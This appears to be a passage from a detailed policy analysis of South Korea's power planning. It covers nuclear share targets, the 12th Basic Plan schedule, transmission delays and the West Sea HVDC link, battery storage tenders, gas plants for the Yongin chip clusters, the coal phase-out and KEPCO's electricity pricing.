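The year chosen largely determines whether new reactors can affect the answer. Under the 11th plan, reactors would produce 248 TWh in 2038. The August forecast puts consumption in 2040 at 847 to 885 TWh, which would require about 920 to 960 TWh of generation if the ratio of KEPCO's sales to national generation stays at its 2025 level. Without further reactors, nuclear power would supply 26 or 27% of that, compared with 31% in 2025 and the 11th plan's projection of 35% for 2038.

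Keeping nuclear's share at 35% in 2040 would require about eight more large reactors. On the official schedule, a reactor approved in January 2027 would not be ready until December 2040, so the planners probably couldn't deliver a 35% minimum for that year if the panel chose one. A cut in the data-centre forecast, which Kim hinted at in October, would raise the share without any new reactors.

Jeong Beom-jin told Kim Gyu-nam that a debate covering only the years up to 2040 made no sense, because the 11th plan already settles supply up to 2038. That would leave only two years to discuss, and the committee drafting the 12th plan could plan for those without a public deliberation. Jeong thinks the government should first work out the best long-term energy mix and then decide which plants to build each year.

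The pro-reduction experts called the demand for a 2050 figure absurd. Seok Kwang-hoon of the Energy Transition Forum, Yun Sun-jin of Seoul National University and Han Byung-hwa of Eugene Investment & Securities said there were no staff or objective data for the task and that two or three weeks were too short, Kim Gyu-nam reported. Jeong Beom-jin conceded that giving a 2050 share without clear evidence was unreasonable, but blamed the commission for asking the experts for one.

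The pro-reduction side is right about the figure. Even the official forecast for 2040 changed greatly within four months, so a forecast for 2050 that experts made in a few weeks would deserve little trust. The government also doesn't need one yet. A reactor that takes as long as the last six would have to enter a Basic Plan by early 2033 to operate in 2050, which leaves time for several revisions.

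But the same experts oppose asking about the general direction after 2040. They say a future government can deal with 2050 in the 17th Basic Plan, about ten years from now. A reactor approved at the end of 2036 would start in late 2050 on the official schedule and in 2053 at the recent pace. Waiting for the 17th plan would therefore rule out new reactors for 2050 almost as surely as deciding against them would.

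The Korean Nuclear Society, an academic association that supports expansion, estimates that keeping nuclear power's share at 30% would take at least 20 new reactors by 2050. If none could start operating before 2040, the country would have to complete two a year throughout the 2040s. Builders and suppliers couldn't begin 20 projects at once in 2033, so a programme of this size would need decisions much sooner than two or four extra reactors would.

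The compromise suits these time limits fairly well. Citizens can judge whether they want nuclear power to grow without knowing demand in 2050, and later plans can set the number of reactors. Its weakness is that "expand" could mean two more reactors or 20. Kim Gyu-nam also feared that the dispute over dates would displace questions about the demand forecast, cost and safety, which matter whichever year is chosen.

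### When the 12th Basic Plan is due

The commission plans to submit its recommendation by the end of 2026. Song writes that the government intends to report its draft of the 12th Basic Plan to the National Assembly in late December or early January. According to Ok, the government intends to complete the final version by February 2027.

The earliest of these dates would give planners about two weeks after the panel's last session to turn a range of percentages into a number of reactors with sites and completion dates. They can do this only if they have already modelled several mixes, and the panel would then in effect be choosing among those. If the panel's range for 2040 includes 26 or 27%, the ministry could leave the decision on Hanbit and Saeul to the 13th plan. By then it should know whether the first data centres have found customers.

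## Transmission lines and the location of industry

New solar parks, wind farms and reactors can supply the mega-projects only if the grid can carry their power there, often over long distances. Honam produced 32% of South Korea's renewable electricity in 2025, according to *Regional dynamics drive South Korea's power market shift* (Won, 2026), an analysis for the data company S&P Global. Jeju, an island off the south coast, is another centre of solar and wind power, and the reactors are on the coasts.

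The capital region uses about 40% of the country's electricity. Seo Byung-gon of the business newspaper *Etoday* reports that it generates 64.8% of what it uses, and Won expects that share to be only about 50% in the decades to 2050. The chip cluster at Yongin will add to the deficit.

### When a line is full

Grid operators can't load every line to its physical limit. Suppose two lines run side by side and each can carry 2 GW. If both carry 1.5 GW and one fails, the other has to carry 3 GW and shuts down as well. The operator therefore has to keep the total at or below 2 GW, half of what the pair could carry.

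Suppose plants in Honam could produce 12 GW at noon on a clear day, local users need 5 GW, and the lines out of the region can safely carry another 5 GW. The operator has to order plants to cut the remaining 2 GW, which is called curtailment. Meanwhile, gas plants near Seoul burn fuel to produce the 2 GW that could not get there. Another solar farm in Honam would add nothing to the national supply at that hour.

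Asia Business Daily's *Connected by 1,070 km of Submarine HVDC* describes severe curtailment of renewables on the full grid and says new solar plants commonly wait a year or more for a connection. Won expects near-term solar curtailment to be worst in Honam, Jeju and the central Chungcheong region. Coal plants on the east coast have also had to reduce their output because of delayed transmission lines.

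KEPCO expects Honam's renewable capacity to grow from 21.3 GW in 2026 to 46.1 GW in 2030 if its grid projects stay on schedule. According to Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Renewable Energy from Honam*, the company plans 13 new lines for this power by 2030, 12 overland and one undersea, and has brought seven of them forward from 2031.

### The West Sea link

The undersea line is the first part of a larger project the government calls the West Coast Energy Highway. KEPCO plans four high-voltage direct current (HVDC) lines of 2 GW each. The table takes its routes and later dates from Asia Business Daily's *'10 Trillion Won' West Coast Power Expressway Project at Risk*, which does not assign each later route to a stage.

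| Route | Capacity | Target |
|---|---:|---|
| Saemangeum to Seohwaseong | 2 GW | 2030, originally 2031 |
| Sin Haenam to Dangjin | 2 GW | 2036 or 2038 |
| Saemangeum to Yeongheung | 2 GW | 2036 or 2038 |
| Sin Haenam to Seoincheon | 2 GW | 2036 or 2038 |

The first section runs 220 km from Saemangeum in Honam to Hwaseong, south-west of Seoul. At full power all year, it would carry 17.5 TWh, about 3% of national generation in 2025. Its 2 GW capacity is also small compared with the 24.8 GW of renewable capacity that KEPCO expects Honam to add by 2030, so the overland lines have to carry most of the power until then.

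KEPCO launched the project on 19 March 2026. By then it had chosen sites for eight converter stations, one for each end of the four lines, and begun designing the cable route. It plans to finish the basic design this year and commission the cable work in early 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *KEPCO Launches Full-Scale Construction of West Coast 'HVDC Energy Highway'*. In June, a climate ministry presentation by Shin described the cable as already under construction, although the project was still in design.

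That leaves less than four years for work that normally takes more than nine. KEPCO is surveying the seabed before it signs the cable contracts so that manufacturers can start production immediately. The first section needs 440 km of cable in two 220 km lengths, and Asia Business Daily's *440km Subsea Cable Deployment Highlights Need for Early Orders* warns of a worldwide supply shortage.

The converters may be a greater risk. The largest South Korean converter of the chosen type handles 200 MW, a tenth of what the first section needs, according to Asia Business Daily's *Technical Standards for West Coast Energy Expressway*. KEPCO hired Hitachi Energy to help write the technical specifications.

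*Hyosung Secures Key HVDC Equipment* (Hong Sung-hyo, 2026) reports that Hyosung Heavy Industries will develop the converter valves and controllers, while four South Korean companies, including Hyosung, develop the transformers. The government wants the transformers ready for use in 2028, after trials around 2027. If the trials fail, KEPCO will have to import equipment or miss the 2030 date. Imports could still deliver the electricity but would do less for domestic industry, so the government may have to choose between these two aims.

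Cost estimates for the link range from 7.9 trillion won for an earlier 620 km design (*11 Trillion Won Market Opens for 'Seohaean Power'*, Asia Business Daily) to about 12 trillion won in an August article by Kim Eun-jae. The first section accounts for 2.8 trillion won. KEPCO already has debts of 205 trillion won, and speakers at a June seminar wanted private companies to build the link and then transfer it to KEPCO (Lee Han-eol, *West Coast Energy Highway to Generate 14.6 Trillion Won in Output*, 2026). KEPCO would borrow less during construction, but the builders would still need to be repaid, probably with a return on their investment.

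### Why direct current

Most of the grid uses alternating current (AC), which changes direction 120 times a second in South Korea. Its main advantage is that transformers can easily raise the voltage for transmission and lower it for users. Power is voltage multiplied by current, and the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. Sending the same power at double the voltage halves the current and cuts the loss to a quarter.

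Alternating current (AC) works badly in long undersea cables. The cable's metal core and outer metal layer are separated by insulation, so they store electric charge. AC has to charge and discharge the cable every time it changes direction, which uses some of the cable's capacity. The longer the cable, the less capacity remains for useful power. Direct current doesn't change direction in normal operation, so it charges the cable only once. But it needs an expensive converter station at each end, so AC is cheaper over short distances.

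The first section will have two conductors, one at +525 kilovolts and the other at -525 kilovolts relative to the ground. With 1,050 kilovolts between them, transmitting 2 GW requires a current of about 1,900 amperes. If one conductor fails, the other can still carry half the power.

Direct current also gives the operator more control. Power on an AC grid spreads over every available path, including lines that are nearly full, but converters can set how much a direct-current line carries. KEPCO chose voltage-source converters, which can quickly reverse the flow and adjust to changes in wind or solar output. Financial News reports that this choice was one reason for replacing two planned 4 GW lines with four smaller ones, because a single unit can currently handle no more than 2 GW.

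Laying cables on the seabed also has a political advantage, because the undersea route avoids villages. KEPCO still has to deal with fishing communities, and is considering more support for them. The converter stations also have to be built on land.

### The line that stops at Hanam

A converter station has blocked the country's other large HVDC project, a 4.6 trillion won overland line from the east coast to the capital region. KEPCO had to deal with 79 villages along the route, according to Edaily. A climate ministry notice (2026) shows that the government first published plans for the eastern sections between October 2022 and September 2023 and has amended them repeatedly since.

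The line is supposed to end at an expanded substation in Hanam, a city on Seoul's eastern edge. Opposition from the city and residents of its Gamil district has delayed the expansion for more than two years. Seoul Shinmun's *Is the 4.6 Trillion Won Power Road Blocked at Its Last Gate?* (2026) warned that the delay could disrupt power to the Yongin chip cluster. Seo puts the possible loss at 300 billion won a year.

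After 17 rounds of talks, residents' representatives accepted a deal to carry out safety checks and construction at the same time (Kim Eun-jae, 2026, *East Seoul Converter Expansion Restarts After Two Years*). The climate ministry thanked them at a ceremony in the National Assembly on 25 November. Household heads in 18 housing complexes then voted on the deal, Newspim reported, and the result on 8 December was a rejection.

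Edaily reported that the government and KEPCO called the work urgent and said they would continue with the procedures the law provides. They may be able to build the station this way, but ignoring a vote they asked for would make the next community less willing to negotiate. The vote also shows that representatives can accept a compromise that most of their neighbours don't want.

Such disputes can last for years. The overland line from Bukdangjin to Sintangjeong, in South Chungcheong, opened in December 2024. Won dates the start of the project to 2003 and uses a target of 2012, which makes the line about 12 years late. Seo counts a delay of seven and a half years from a later target of June 2017.

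### How many projects are late

At the August public forum on the 12th Basic Plan, speakers said 30 of 54 transmission projects in the 11th plan would probably be late. Ryu and Asia Business Daily both describe the 54 projects as transmission lines and substations, but neither lists them or says how long the delays are expected to last. The number of late projects doesn't measure how much power would fail to reach users, because a small substation counts as much as a line from Honam to Seoul.

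Data that KEPCO gave to a member of the National Assembly are more reliable. The table combines figures from Seo and from Lee Su-jeong's *Transmission Grid Blocked by Complaints and Permits* (2026).

| What the count covers | Result |
|---|---|
| 104 main entries in the 7th to 10th Basic Plans | 19 finished on time, 68 late, 17 not yet due |
| The same entries without repeats | 31 late projects, 16 of them unfinished |
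| KEPCO projects over the past 20 years | 283 currently behind schedule |

The percentage of late entries exaggerates the problem because a delayed project can appear in several plans. A better measure is the total delay across the 31 separate projects, which is 1,454 months, or an average of nearly four years each. These figures will grow until KEPCO finishes the last 16 projects. Lines and substations of 345 kilovolts or more take about ten years to build.

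Residents' complaints are the most common cause of delay for transmission lines, but they account for only 40 of the 136 late lines. Delays in earlier or related work account for 31 and permits for 28, and some of these delays may also have begun with local opposition. Of the 147 late substations, 49 were delayed for reasons connected with industrial estates or customers, so demand is sometimes further behind schedule than the grid.

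The Korea Times (2025) reported that in August 2025 the new government planned to expand the transmission network from 37,169 to 48,592 circuit-kilometres by 2030. (A 10 km line with two circuits counts as 20 circuit-kilometres.) If a large line takes ten years, most of those opening by 2030 must already have been well advanced in 2025.

### Faster permits and more compensation

The ministry wants lines to be ready ahead of demand. A line can take ten years to build and a data centre three, so if KEPCO starts the line only when a customer applies, the data centre may go without full power for seven years. KEPCO plans to spend 72.8 trillion won on the grid by 2038, but it set that budget before the government announced the mega-projects.

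Lee Jongsoo of Seoul National University argued at the August forum that the government should judge grid investments by national competitiveness instead of economic return. That would help justify the first line to a new industrial region, which has few customers when planning starts. But the test is so vague that almost any line could pass it, and the substations that still lack customers show that a wrong forecast costs money.

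More money would not be enough. Edaily reported in August that local opposition and slow permits had kept money already budgeted for the grid from being spent. The main legal remedy is the National Backbone Power Grid Expansion Act, in force since 26 September 2025. It puts a committee under the prime minister in charge, gives local communities 60 days to respond and increases compensation for landowners. The government has designated 99 projects under the act, according to Transformers Magazine.

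A project gets the law's special treatment only if it is designated. The National Assembly Budget Office found that most of KEPCO's state-subsidised grid projects for the mega-projects still lacked designation in October 2026, Lee Su-jeong reports. Only the support for putting lines underground had it. The government can fix this quickly, but it can't resolve the opposition in Hanam as quickly.

On 5 August, the climate ministry met residents who oppose new lines and presented a plan to reduce that opposition. The plan would combine new lines with existing ones to cut the number of new towers by up to 40%, and put more cable underground near homes (Lee Jun-hee, *Climate Ministry Offers Answer to Grid Conflicts*, 2026). Underground cables cost more, but may be worth it where they prevent years of delay.

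Under a draft decree of 22 October, up to two-thirds of the support paid to municipalities along a transmission line would go to the areas closest to it. The decree would also increase support for renewable projects in which residents invest. These changes would do more for people who live near the towers than for those who object to a line's purpose. In South Chungcheong, more than 20 civic groups and progressive parties have formed a committee against lines from Honam to Seoul, which would cross their province to serve users elsewhere.

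### Who gets to connect

The first-come, first-served rule has let developers hold grid capacity that they don't use. The ministry has recovered 7.9 GW of it, equal to 13% of the renewable capacity the country still has to add to reach 100 GW. This recovered capacity requires no new towers, but the ministry can recover each unused right only once.

Connecting projects by need, as the ministry proposed in February, should prevent new blockages. For example, an operator could move a battery in Honam ahead of another solar farm in the queue because the battery would free space at noon on a full line. But officials would have to decide what the grid needs, and developers who lose their place will want an explanation. Published criteria and deadlines would make the decisions easier to defend.

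The government also plans to publish the spare capacity at 345-kilovolt substations, according to The Korea Times. Companies could then see where a large site can get power before they buy land, which should reduce speculative applications.

### Moving industry to the power

A factory next to a power plant needs fewer long transmission lines. South Korea has usually chosen industrial sites first and then extended the grid to them. Lee Jongsoo proposed that the government secure enough power before deciding where industry should go. The ministry's 5 August plan takes the same approach and would place chip plants, data centres and robot factories in regions that generate plenty of power.

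The four Honam fabs are the main test. With 6.3 GW of demand and Park Wooyoung's load factor of 80%, they would use about 44 TWh a year. KEPCO expects Honam to have 46.1 GW of renewables in 2030, which would produce about 69 TWh a year at Park's capacity factor. Based on annual totals, the fabs could therefore use nearly two-thirds of this output. Without them, that power would need other users or lines to the north.

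The hourly balance is less favourable. If half of the renewable capacity were producing at noon, it would supply 23 GW, and the fabs could use little more than a quarter of that. At night the fabs would compete with other users for the output of the Hanbit reactors or need power from elsewhere. Honam would still need strong connections to other regions, but would sometimes use them to import electricity. The West Sea link could carry these imports because its converters can reverse the flow.

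Kim Eun-jae reported in August that the government has kept the first section of the link unchanged but may revise the later ones in the 12th Basic Plan because of the new demand in Honam. That is sensible while Samsung still calls Gwangju a candidate site. If the fabs go elsewhere, Honam will have much more power to export.

Even a site in Honam needs new lines. The ministry wants to deliver the first power by June 2030, using nearby 345-kilovolt lines and possibly some underground cable (Asia Business Daily's *Government to Begin Phase 1 Power Supply to Honam Semiconductor Cluster*). Edaily's *Outline of the Honam Chip Cluster's Grid* (2026) reports that the first supply line should be ready by the end of 2029. One route under consideration follows a river and a local road from a substation that KEPCO is still building.

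The consultancy Wood Mackenzie warned in July of a transmission bottleneck and forecast 19.1 GW of demand against 16.8 GW of supply (Park Ji-eun, 2026, *South-Western Fabs Need the Power of Two Reactors*). The demand figure must cover much more than the fabs, but the 2.3 GW gap is in the middle of the ministry's range of 1.3 to 3.3 GW for Honam.

Chip makers have good reasons to stay near Seoul despite the shortage of power. A fab needs thousands of specialised workers and quick help from suppliers when a machine stops. Engineers may not want to move their families, and suppliers may not open a second base for four fabs that might open late. Cheaper electricity in Honam would offset some of these disadvantages, but it can't create a supplier network by 2030.

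Data centres are easier to move because they need few permanent staff. Their operators often prefer sites near users to reduce network delay, but the physical delay within South Korea is small. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a signal takes about 3 milliseconds to travel 300 km and back. That delay matters for financial trading and for databases that constantly synchronise with each other. It makes little difference to users of a chatbot that takes a second to answer, and none when a company is training a model.

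The companies in the first stage of the mega-projects have chosen regions outside greater Seoul. GS plans 2.4 GW of data centres in the north-eastern province of Gangwon. If the company builds near the coast, they could use some of the power stranded by the dispute in Hanam. However, some of the plants with spare output there burn coal. Running them more would help the data centres open on time, but it would break Kim Sung-whan's promise that AI demand would not increase the use of coal.

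## Supply when sun and wind are low: storage, gas and coal

Chip plants and data centres use nearly as much electricity at three in the morning as at noon, but most of the capacity the government wants to add by 2030 is solar. A 1 GW data centre with a load factor of 75% would use 18 GWh a day. To run on solar power alone, it would need 5 GW of panels, because each gigawatt produces 3.6 GWh a day at a capacity factor of 15%. If the panels produced useful power for ten hours a day, storage would have to supply 10.5 GWh for the other 14 hours.

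The table scales this up to the 18.4 GW of data centres in the mega-projects. It assumes that batteries return 85% of the energy that goes into them.

| Illustration: solar power only | 1 GW data centre | 18.4 GW of data centres |
|---|---:|---:|
| Daily consumption | 18 GWh | 331 GWh |
| Solar panels | 5 GW | 92 GW |
| Extra panels to cover battery losses | 0.5 GW | 9 GW |
| Storage for 14 dark hours | 10.5 GWh | 193 GWh |
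| Extra storage for a week with half the usual sunshine | 63 GWh | 1,160 GWh |

Nobody plans to run the data centres this way. The real system needs less storage because wind farms also produce at night and reactors provide steady output. The last two rows describe different problems, because storage for the night can earn money every day, while storage for a cloudy week would stand idle for most of the year.

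### Batteries and pumped storage

A battery can respond within a fraction of a second, which helps the grid recover when a power station fails. Most large batteries supply full power for a few hours. Doubling that time takes roughly twice as many cells, so long-duration storage is expensive.

Pumped-storage hydropower uses two reservoirs at different heights. Pumps move water uphill when power is plentiful, and the water later flows down through turbines, typically for six to ten hours. The cycle loses about a fifth to a quarter of the energy. The plants can last more than 50 years, but they need mountain sites and take a long time to build.

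South Korea has seven pumped-storage plants totalling 4.7 GW. In 2019, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power chose Yeongdong, Hongcheon and Pocheon as sites for another 1.8 GW, due to open in the first half of the 2030s. The August briefing promised more pumped storage, but Jung gives no amount. A site chosen now would probably open too late for the first data centres and fabs, so additional storage for them has to come mainly from batteries.

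### The battery tenders

The Korea Power Exchange buys battery capacity through tenders. Companies bid to build and run storage stations using batteries from a maker they choose, and winners receive 15-year contracts. On 26 November 2026 the exchange and the climate ministry selected preferred bidders in the third round, the largest so far. Hwang Se-woong (2026), in *Preferred Bidders Chosen in Third Storage Tender*, reports that about 60 companies took part and that the final award was due on 4 December.

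The government did not publish the names of the third-round operators. The table's third-round figures for battery makers' shares come from *The Government's Storage Market Seesaws* (Jang Sang-yu, 2026), which cites industry sources. The figures for the first two rounds come from *Why LG Energy Solution Skipped the Third Storage Tender* (Park Ji-eun, 2026).

| Round | Total (MW) | Samsung SDI (MW) | SK On (MW) | LG Energy Solution (MW) |
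|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First, 2025 | 563 | 427 | 0 | 136 |
| Second, early 2026 | 565 | 202 | 284 | 79 |
| Third, November 2026 | 1,194 | 751 | 443 | 0 |
| Total | 2,322 | 1,380 | 727 | 215 |

The total slightly exceeds the 2.22 GW that the 11th Basic Plan requires from these tenders by 2029 (Hwang Se-woong, *Third Storage Tender Approaches*, 2026). In August the industry expected the third round to cover only the roughly 540 MW needed for 2028. Edaily reports that the plan calls for another 600 MW in 2029, so the government appears to have bought two years' worth of storage at once.

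The government can therefore meet its storage target if the winners build on time. They must get generation licences by August 2027 and finish construction by February 2029. But planners set the target before the mega-projects, and the 12th plan has to set a new one. The third round is for six-hour storage, according to Enerdata's *South Korea launches tender for 1.2 GW/7.1 GWh of energy storage* (2026). At six hours each, all three rounds would hold about 14 GWh, which in the illustration is enough to power 1.3 GW of data centres through the night. The ministry plans a fourth tender in the first half of 2027.

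Eleven of the 14 sites in the third round are in Honam, where batteries can charge at noon and send the power north in the evening, when the lines have spare capacity. According to *LG, Samsung and SK Clash over 1.18 GW* (Hwang Se-woong, 2026), the exchange also opened the tender to more substations and published those where a battery would relieve overloading most. Jeju is windy, so batteries there often need to charge at night as well. Operators on the island can therefore choose a 25-year contract if their equipment can charge and discharge twice a day for that long.

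Under a separate programme for local grids, the ministry wants 700 MW of batteries by 2030 so that it can connect 1 GW of renewables without waiting for new lines, Argus reports.

Competition has pushed prices down. Park Ji-eun reports that average bids fell from the 30-won range per kilowatt-hour in the first round to the 20-won range in the second. LG Energy Solution, the country's largest battery maker, stayed out of the third, saying it would rather concentrate its limited resources than compete on price for orders. It has orders for 160 GWh in North America, more than 20 times the size of the third tender. Data centres and grid investment are driving demand there, so AI companies abroad are competing with the South Korean grid for batteries.

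Overnight storage is more affordable than these quantities suggest. Park Ji-eun puts the cost of the third round at about 2 trillion won, or 280 billion won per gigawatt-hour. At that price, the 10.5 GWh in the illustration would cost about 3 trillion won, less than 5% of the expected 65 trillion won cost of a gigawatt of data centre. Covering the cloudy week as well would cost another 18 trillion won. Developers could plausibly pay for overnight storage, but the cloudy week needs another solution, and the government plans to use gas.

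### Gas plants for the chip complexes

On 12 August, eight days after presenting its plan for clean power, the ministry signed an agreement under which three gas plants of 1 GW each, due by 2032, will provide the initial supply for Samsung's site at Yongin, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry, Jeonnam-Gwangju Integrated Metropolitan City, KEPCO, and Corporations Participate*. KEPCO would then expand existing lines by 2035 and later build new ones to the east coast and central regions. Samsung plans six fabs at Yongin by 2041.

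The three plants would supply a third of the site's eventual 9 GW. SK hynix's neighbouring site needs another 6 GW, and *KEPCO Aims to Settle Honam's 6 GW This Year* (Hwang Se-woong, 2026) reports that the company has signed agreements for all of it. The first Honam fabs are to receive 3 GW through a branch from an existing line, so their power will come from whatever plants are running on the grid.

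The ministry describes the Yongin plants as replacements for ageing coal plants. They can replace the coal plants' capacity, but if they also supply new fabs, they cannot replace all of the coal plants' output.

In 2023 the carbon neutrality committee of the Democratic Party, which now governs, demanded that the previous government cancel six gas plants at Yongin and plan for renewables instead, as The Asia Business Daily's *Declared RE100... The Power Supply Dilemma of Yongin Semiconductor Cluster* reported. The trade ministry approved the six plants in April 2025. The August 2026 agreement refers to three plants, but the total capacity is still 3 GW.

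Environmental groups have challenged the project twice. Activists from Solutions for Our Climate and 16 citizens sued over the approval of the whole complex, arguing that the government had miscalculated the complex's emissions and how to reduce them. On 15 January 2026, the Seoul Administrative Court accepted their right to sue but ruled against them. The Asia Business Daily's *Court Rules Yongin Semiconductor Cluster Approval Lawful* reports that the judges found the climate assessment partly insufficient, but not so poor that it amounted to no assessment at all.

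In the other lawsuit, filed in 2025, Greenpeace East Asia, 450 citizens and a regional environmental group asked the same court to revoke the gas plants' permits, according to Greenpeace's *Citizens, NGOs sue to halt construction of LNG plants near Seoul*. They object that a presidential decree lets the government approve a power plant before reviewing its environmental effects. By the time of the review, the choice between gas and renewables has already been made. The January ruling did not settle this question because it concerned the industrial complex rather than the power permits.

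The complex's climate assessment estimates that the six plants would emit nearly 9.8 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so the estimate implies around 24 TWh of generation a year and a capacity factor of 93%. Plants that ran only when renewables fell short would produce and emit much less. At that output, the six plants would be a main source of supply, which does not fit Kim Sung-whan's description of gas as a backup.

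SK hynix's site has its own planned gas plant of about 1 GW, which would supply both electricity and heat. The Asia Business Daily reported that the government approved it in August 2024, when the owners hoped to finish it in the second half of 2026. A year later, Global Energy Monitor's *Yongin Semiconductor Cluster power station* still listed it as in pre-construction, so that date was already doubtful.

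Fabs need heat and steam to keep their cleanrooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They would still need them with a large share of renewable electricity, although electric boilers and heat pumps could supply part of the heat and steam. Before approving the plant, the ministry then in charge questioned whether heat alone justified its size, since SK hynix's other factories use boilers or smaller plants of their own (The Asia Business Daily's *SK E&S LNG Power Plant Not Allowed*).

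Gas also matters at the Ulsan data centre that SK is building with Amazon. SK companies have a gas-fired power station and a stake in a liquefied gas terminal in the city, which made the location attractive. A local gas plant can supply a data centre without waiting for a long power line, but its electricity isn't carbon-free.

### The promise to close the coal plants

The government plans to close all 60 coal plants by 2040. The 10th Basic Plan, approved in January 2023, had already scheduled 28 coal plants for conversion to gas by 2036.

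Reusing the old sites and their grid connections saves time but may leave neighbours with less influence. In November, Hankyoreh 21's *Unit 1 Ten Years Ago Was Already Today's Unit 2* (2026) reported that a court had rejected a lawsuit by residents near a gas plant in Andong, in the south-east. The magazine concluded that the ruling lets companies skip consultation when they build on an existing site.

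The new demand makes the 2040 date much harder to meet. Jeong Jong-o reports that the forecast of annual consumption in 2040 rose by about 190 TWh in four months. That is more than coal plants produced in 2025, which was roughly 170 TWh. The table gives a rough estimate of the gap without coal, based on the August outlook for renewables, Park Wooyoung's capacity factor and the 11th plan's nuclear output for 2038.

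| Supply and demand in 2040 without coal | TWh |
|---|---:|
| Generation needed under the August forecast | 920–960 |
| 220 GW of renewables | 330 |
| Nuclear power | 250 |
| Gas at its 2025 level | 160 |
| Remaining gap | 180–220 |

The gap could be about 60 TWh smaller, since offshore wind should produce more per gigawatt than Park's average. A lower forecast for data centre demand would reduce it further. The 11th plan also counts on about 105 TWh from hydrogen, ammonia, fuel cells and other sources in 2038, but these supplied only about 12 TWh in 2024. If they fall short, South Korea would have to burn more gas, build renewables even faster or keep some coal plants open.

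The government is preparing to have both gas and coal power available when sun and wind are low. On 18 August Kim said that some increase in gas power was unavoidable. Jeong Jong-o describes a bill that would support coal workers and the regions that lose their plants, and would also let the government keep some of the closed plants as a "security" reserve.

Three weeks later, Kim described a plan to meet rising demand without expanding coal or gas generation. The two statements are compatible only if gas capacity grows but the plants run for fewer hours. The distinction between capacity and generation also applies to the coal reserve. A plant that starts a few times in a decade emits little, though somebody has to pay for its maintenance and trained staff. But a government short of power could easily run the plants more often, so the bill's effect depends on who can order them to start and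 under what conditions.

A representative of Solutions for Our Climate told Jeong that adding large plants and keeping old coal plants in reserve would reverse the energy transition. Critics of the forecast also fear that uncertain demand will be used to justify fossil-fuel plants that the country doesn't need. They want the 12th plan to include scenarios with lower demand and to add capacity only as companies actually invest. Waiting for that investment is sensible for gas plants, which take only a few years to build once they have permits, but less so for transmission lines.

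### How much demand can move

The other way to balance the grid is to use less electricity when supply is low. Jeong Taek-jung, who chairs the Korea RE100 Council, said storage, flexible demand and market reform should help the country get more from existing plants. Choi In-seon of H Energy added that targets are not enough, because companies will invest in storage and flexible demand only if the market rewards them.

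Data centres can delay some work when power is short. Companies training AI models regularly save their progress, so they can pause and resume from the last saved point. They can also delay processing video or indexing documents. Chatbot users expect an answer within seconds, so operators can't postpone that work, but they may be able to send it to a data centre in a region with more power. South Korea is small enough that cloudy or windless weather can affect most of it at once, which limits the benefit of moving work within the country.

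If a third of the data centres' average load could pause for four hours in the evening, that would free 4.6 GW with all 18.4 GW built. This amounts to about 18 GWh, more than all the batteries in the three tenders can hold. But pausing computing costs far more than storing electricity. At 65 trillion won per gigawatt and a working life of five years, each kilowatt-hour of lost computing wastes about 1,500 won of investment. Storing a kilowatt-hour in a battery costs around 50 won, before interest and losses, if the battery runs daily for 15 years.

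Operators would therefore rather pay for batteries than pause every evening. But a battery that runs only ten times a year costs nearly 1,900 won per kilowatt-hour, so pausing is cheaper for rare emergencies. A grid contract could require data centres to reduce demand for, say, 50 hours a year in return for an earlier connection. It would also have to limit diesel generators, or operators could run them to cut their demand on the grid and increase pollution nearby.

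Chip plants have far less flexibility. A memory chip goes through hundreds of steps over several months, and many machines have to hold a precise temperature, pressure or vacuum. Even a brief power interruption can ruin wafers in process, the silicon discs that carry the chips. In February 2021, a Texas utility cut power to Samsung's Austin plant during a winter storm, and the plant took more than a month to return to normal production. Chip plants can adjust some cooling and office loads, but nearly all of the 140 TWh a year that Park expects chip clusters to use needs uninterrupted supply.

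### Gas as a bridge

The best argument for gas is that Samsung's first Yongin fabs need power before new reactors or long transmission lines are likely to be ready. Gas plants can also run through a cloudy week, and they emit less than half as much carbon dioxide as coal plants for the same electricity. A Financial News (2026) editorial welcomed the January ruling and stressed Yongin's demand of about 15 GW. It also warned of chaos if the world shut every coal and gas plant, but the plaintiffs opposed only new plants for one complex.

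Environmental groups reply that gas plants would run too long to serve as a bridge to clean energy. A plant that opens in 2032 and runs for 30 years would operate until 2062, twelve years after the country is supposed to reach carbon neutrality. South Korea would also have to import the gas, and months earlier, war in the Middle East had exposed the risk of depending on imported fuel.

Greenpeace (2025) calculated that supplying Yongin's 3 GW from local renewables instead of gas could save up to 30 trillion won by 2050. One of its scenarios for Samsung covers half the electricity with solar contracts and half with renewable certificates. Certificates don't provide electricity at night, though the savings may be real. At an 80% load factor, 3 GW of chip production uses 21 TWh a year. Generating that from solar alone would take about 16 GW of panels, and covering 14 hours of darkness would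 take 34 GWh of storage, more than twice what all three tenders provide. Local solar could replace much of the gas, but the complex would still need wind power, new lines or some backup plants.

Neither approach would make Yongin's electricity clean at every hour. Solar contracts and certificates could satisfy the annual test and the RE100 commitment even while the fabs used coal and gas power after dark. Power from gas plants would fail both tests, but the plants could still fit Kim's national promise if coal generation fell by at least as much as gas generation rose. At the output implied by the climate assessment, offsetting the three Yongin plants alone would mean cutting coal generation by about 24 TWh, a seventh of its 2025 total.

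## Electricity prices, purchase contracts and the new regulator

KEPCO has to recover the cost of new lines, storage and backup plants from its customers, but the government decides what it may charge. The price reforms in the August briefing would cut rates for many large users just as KEPCO needs more money for the grid.

### How the government sets prices

KEPCO submits proposed rate changes to the climate ministry. The Electricity Commission, a body within the ministry, reviews them, and the minister decides after consulting the finance ministry, which wants to limit inflation. A large user pays a base charge that depends on its peak demand and an energy charge for each kilowatt-hour. A quarterly fuel-cost adjustment can add or subtract up to 5 won per kilowatt-hour.

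Industrial users paid an average of 181.9 won per kilowatt-hour in 2025 (Joo, 2026, *Regional Industrial Electricity Rates to Fall by up to 10%*). Data centres pay the "general" rate for shops and offices, although they run day and night like factories. That rate averaged 172.99 won at the end of 2025, 35% more than in 2021 (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026, *No Word on the AI Data Centre Rate*). Factories therefore pay more per kilowatt-hour than offices, even though steady high-voltage users generally cost less to supply.

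These rates don't cover KEPCO's costs. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up fuel prices in 2022, the government held back rate increases to protect households and businesses. *Why Kepco wants five years of chipmakers' power bills upfront* (Jo, 2026) reports that sales covered about 65% of KEPCO's recognised supply costs that year and 78% in 2025. Prices would have had to be 28% higher to recover the full costs in 2025. KEPCO's group still makes an operating profit. This is possible because group profit includes the generating subsidiaries' earnings, and recognised costs normally include a return on capital.

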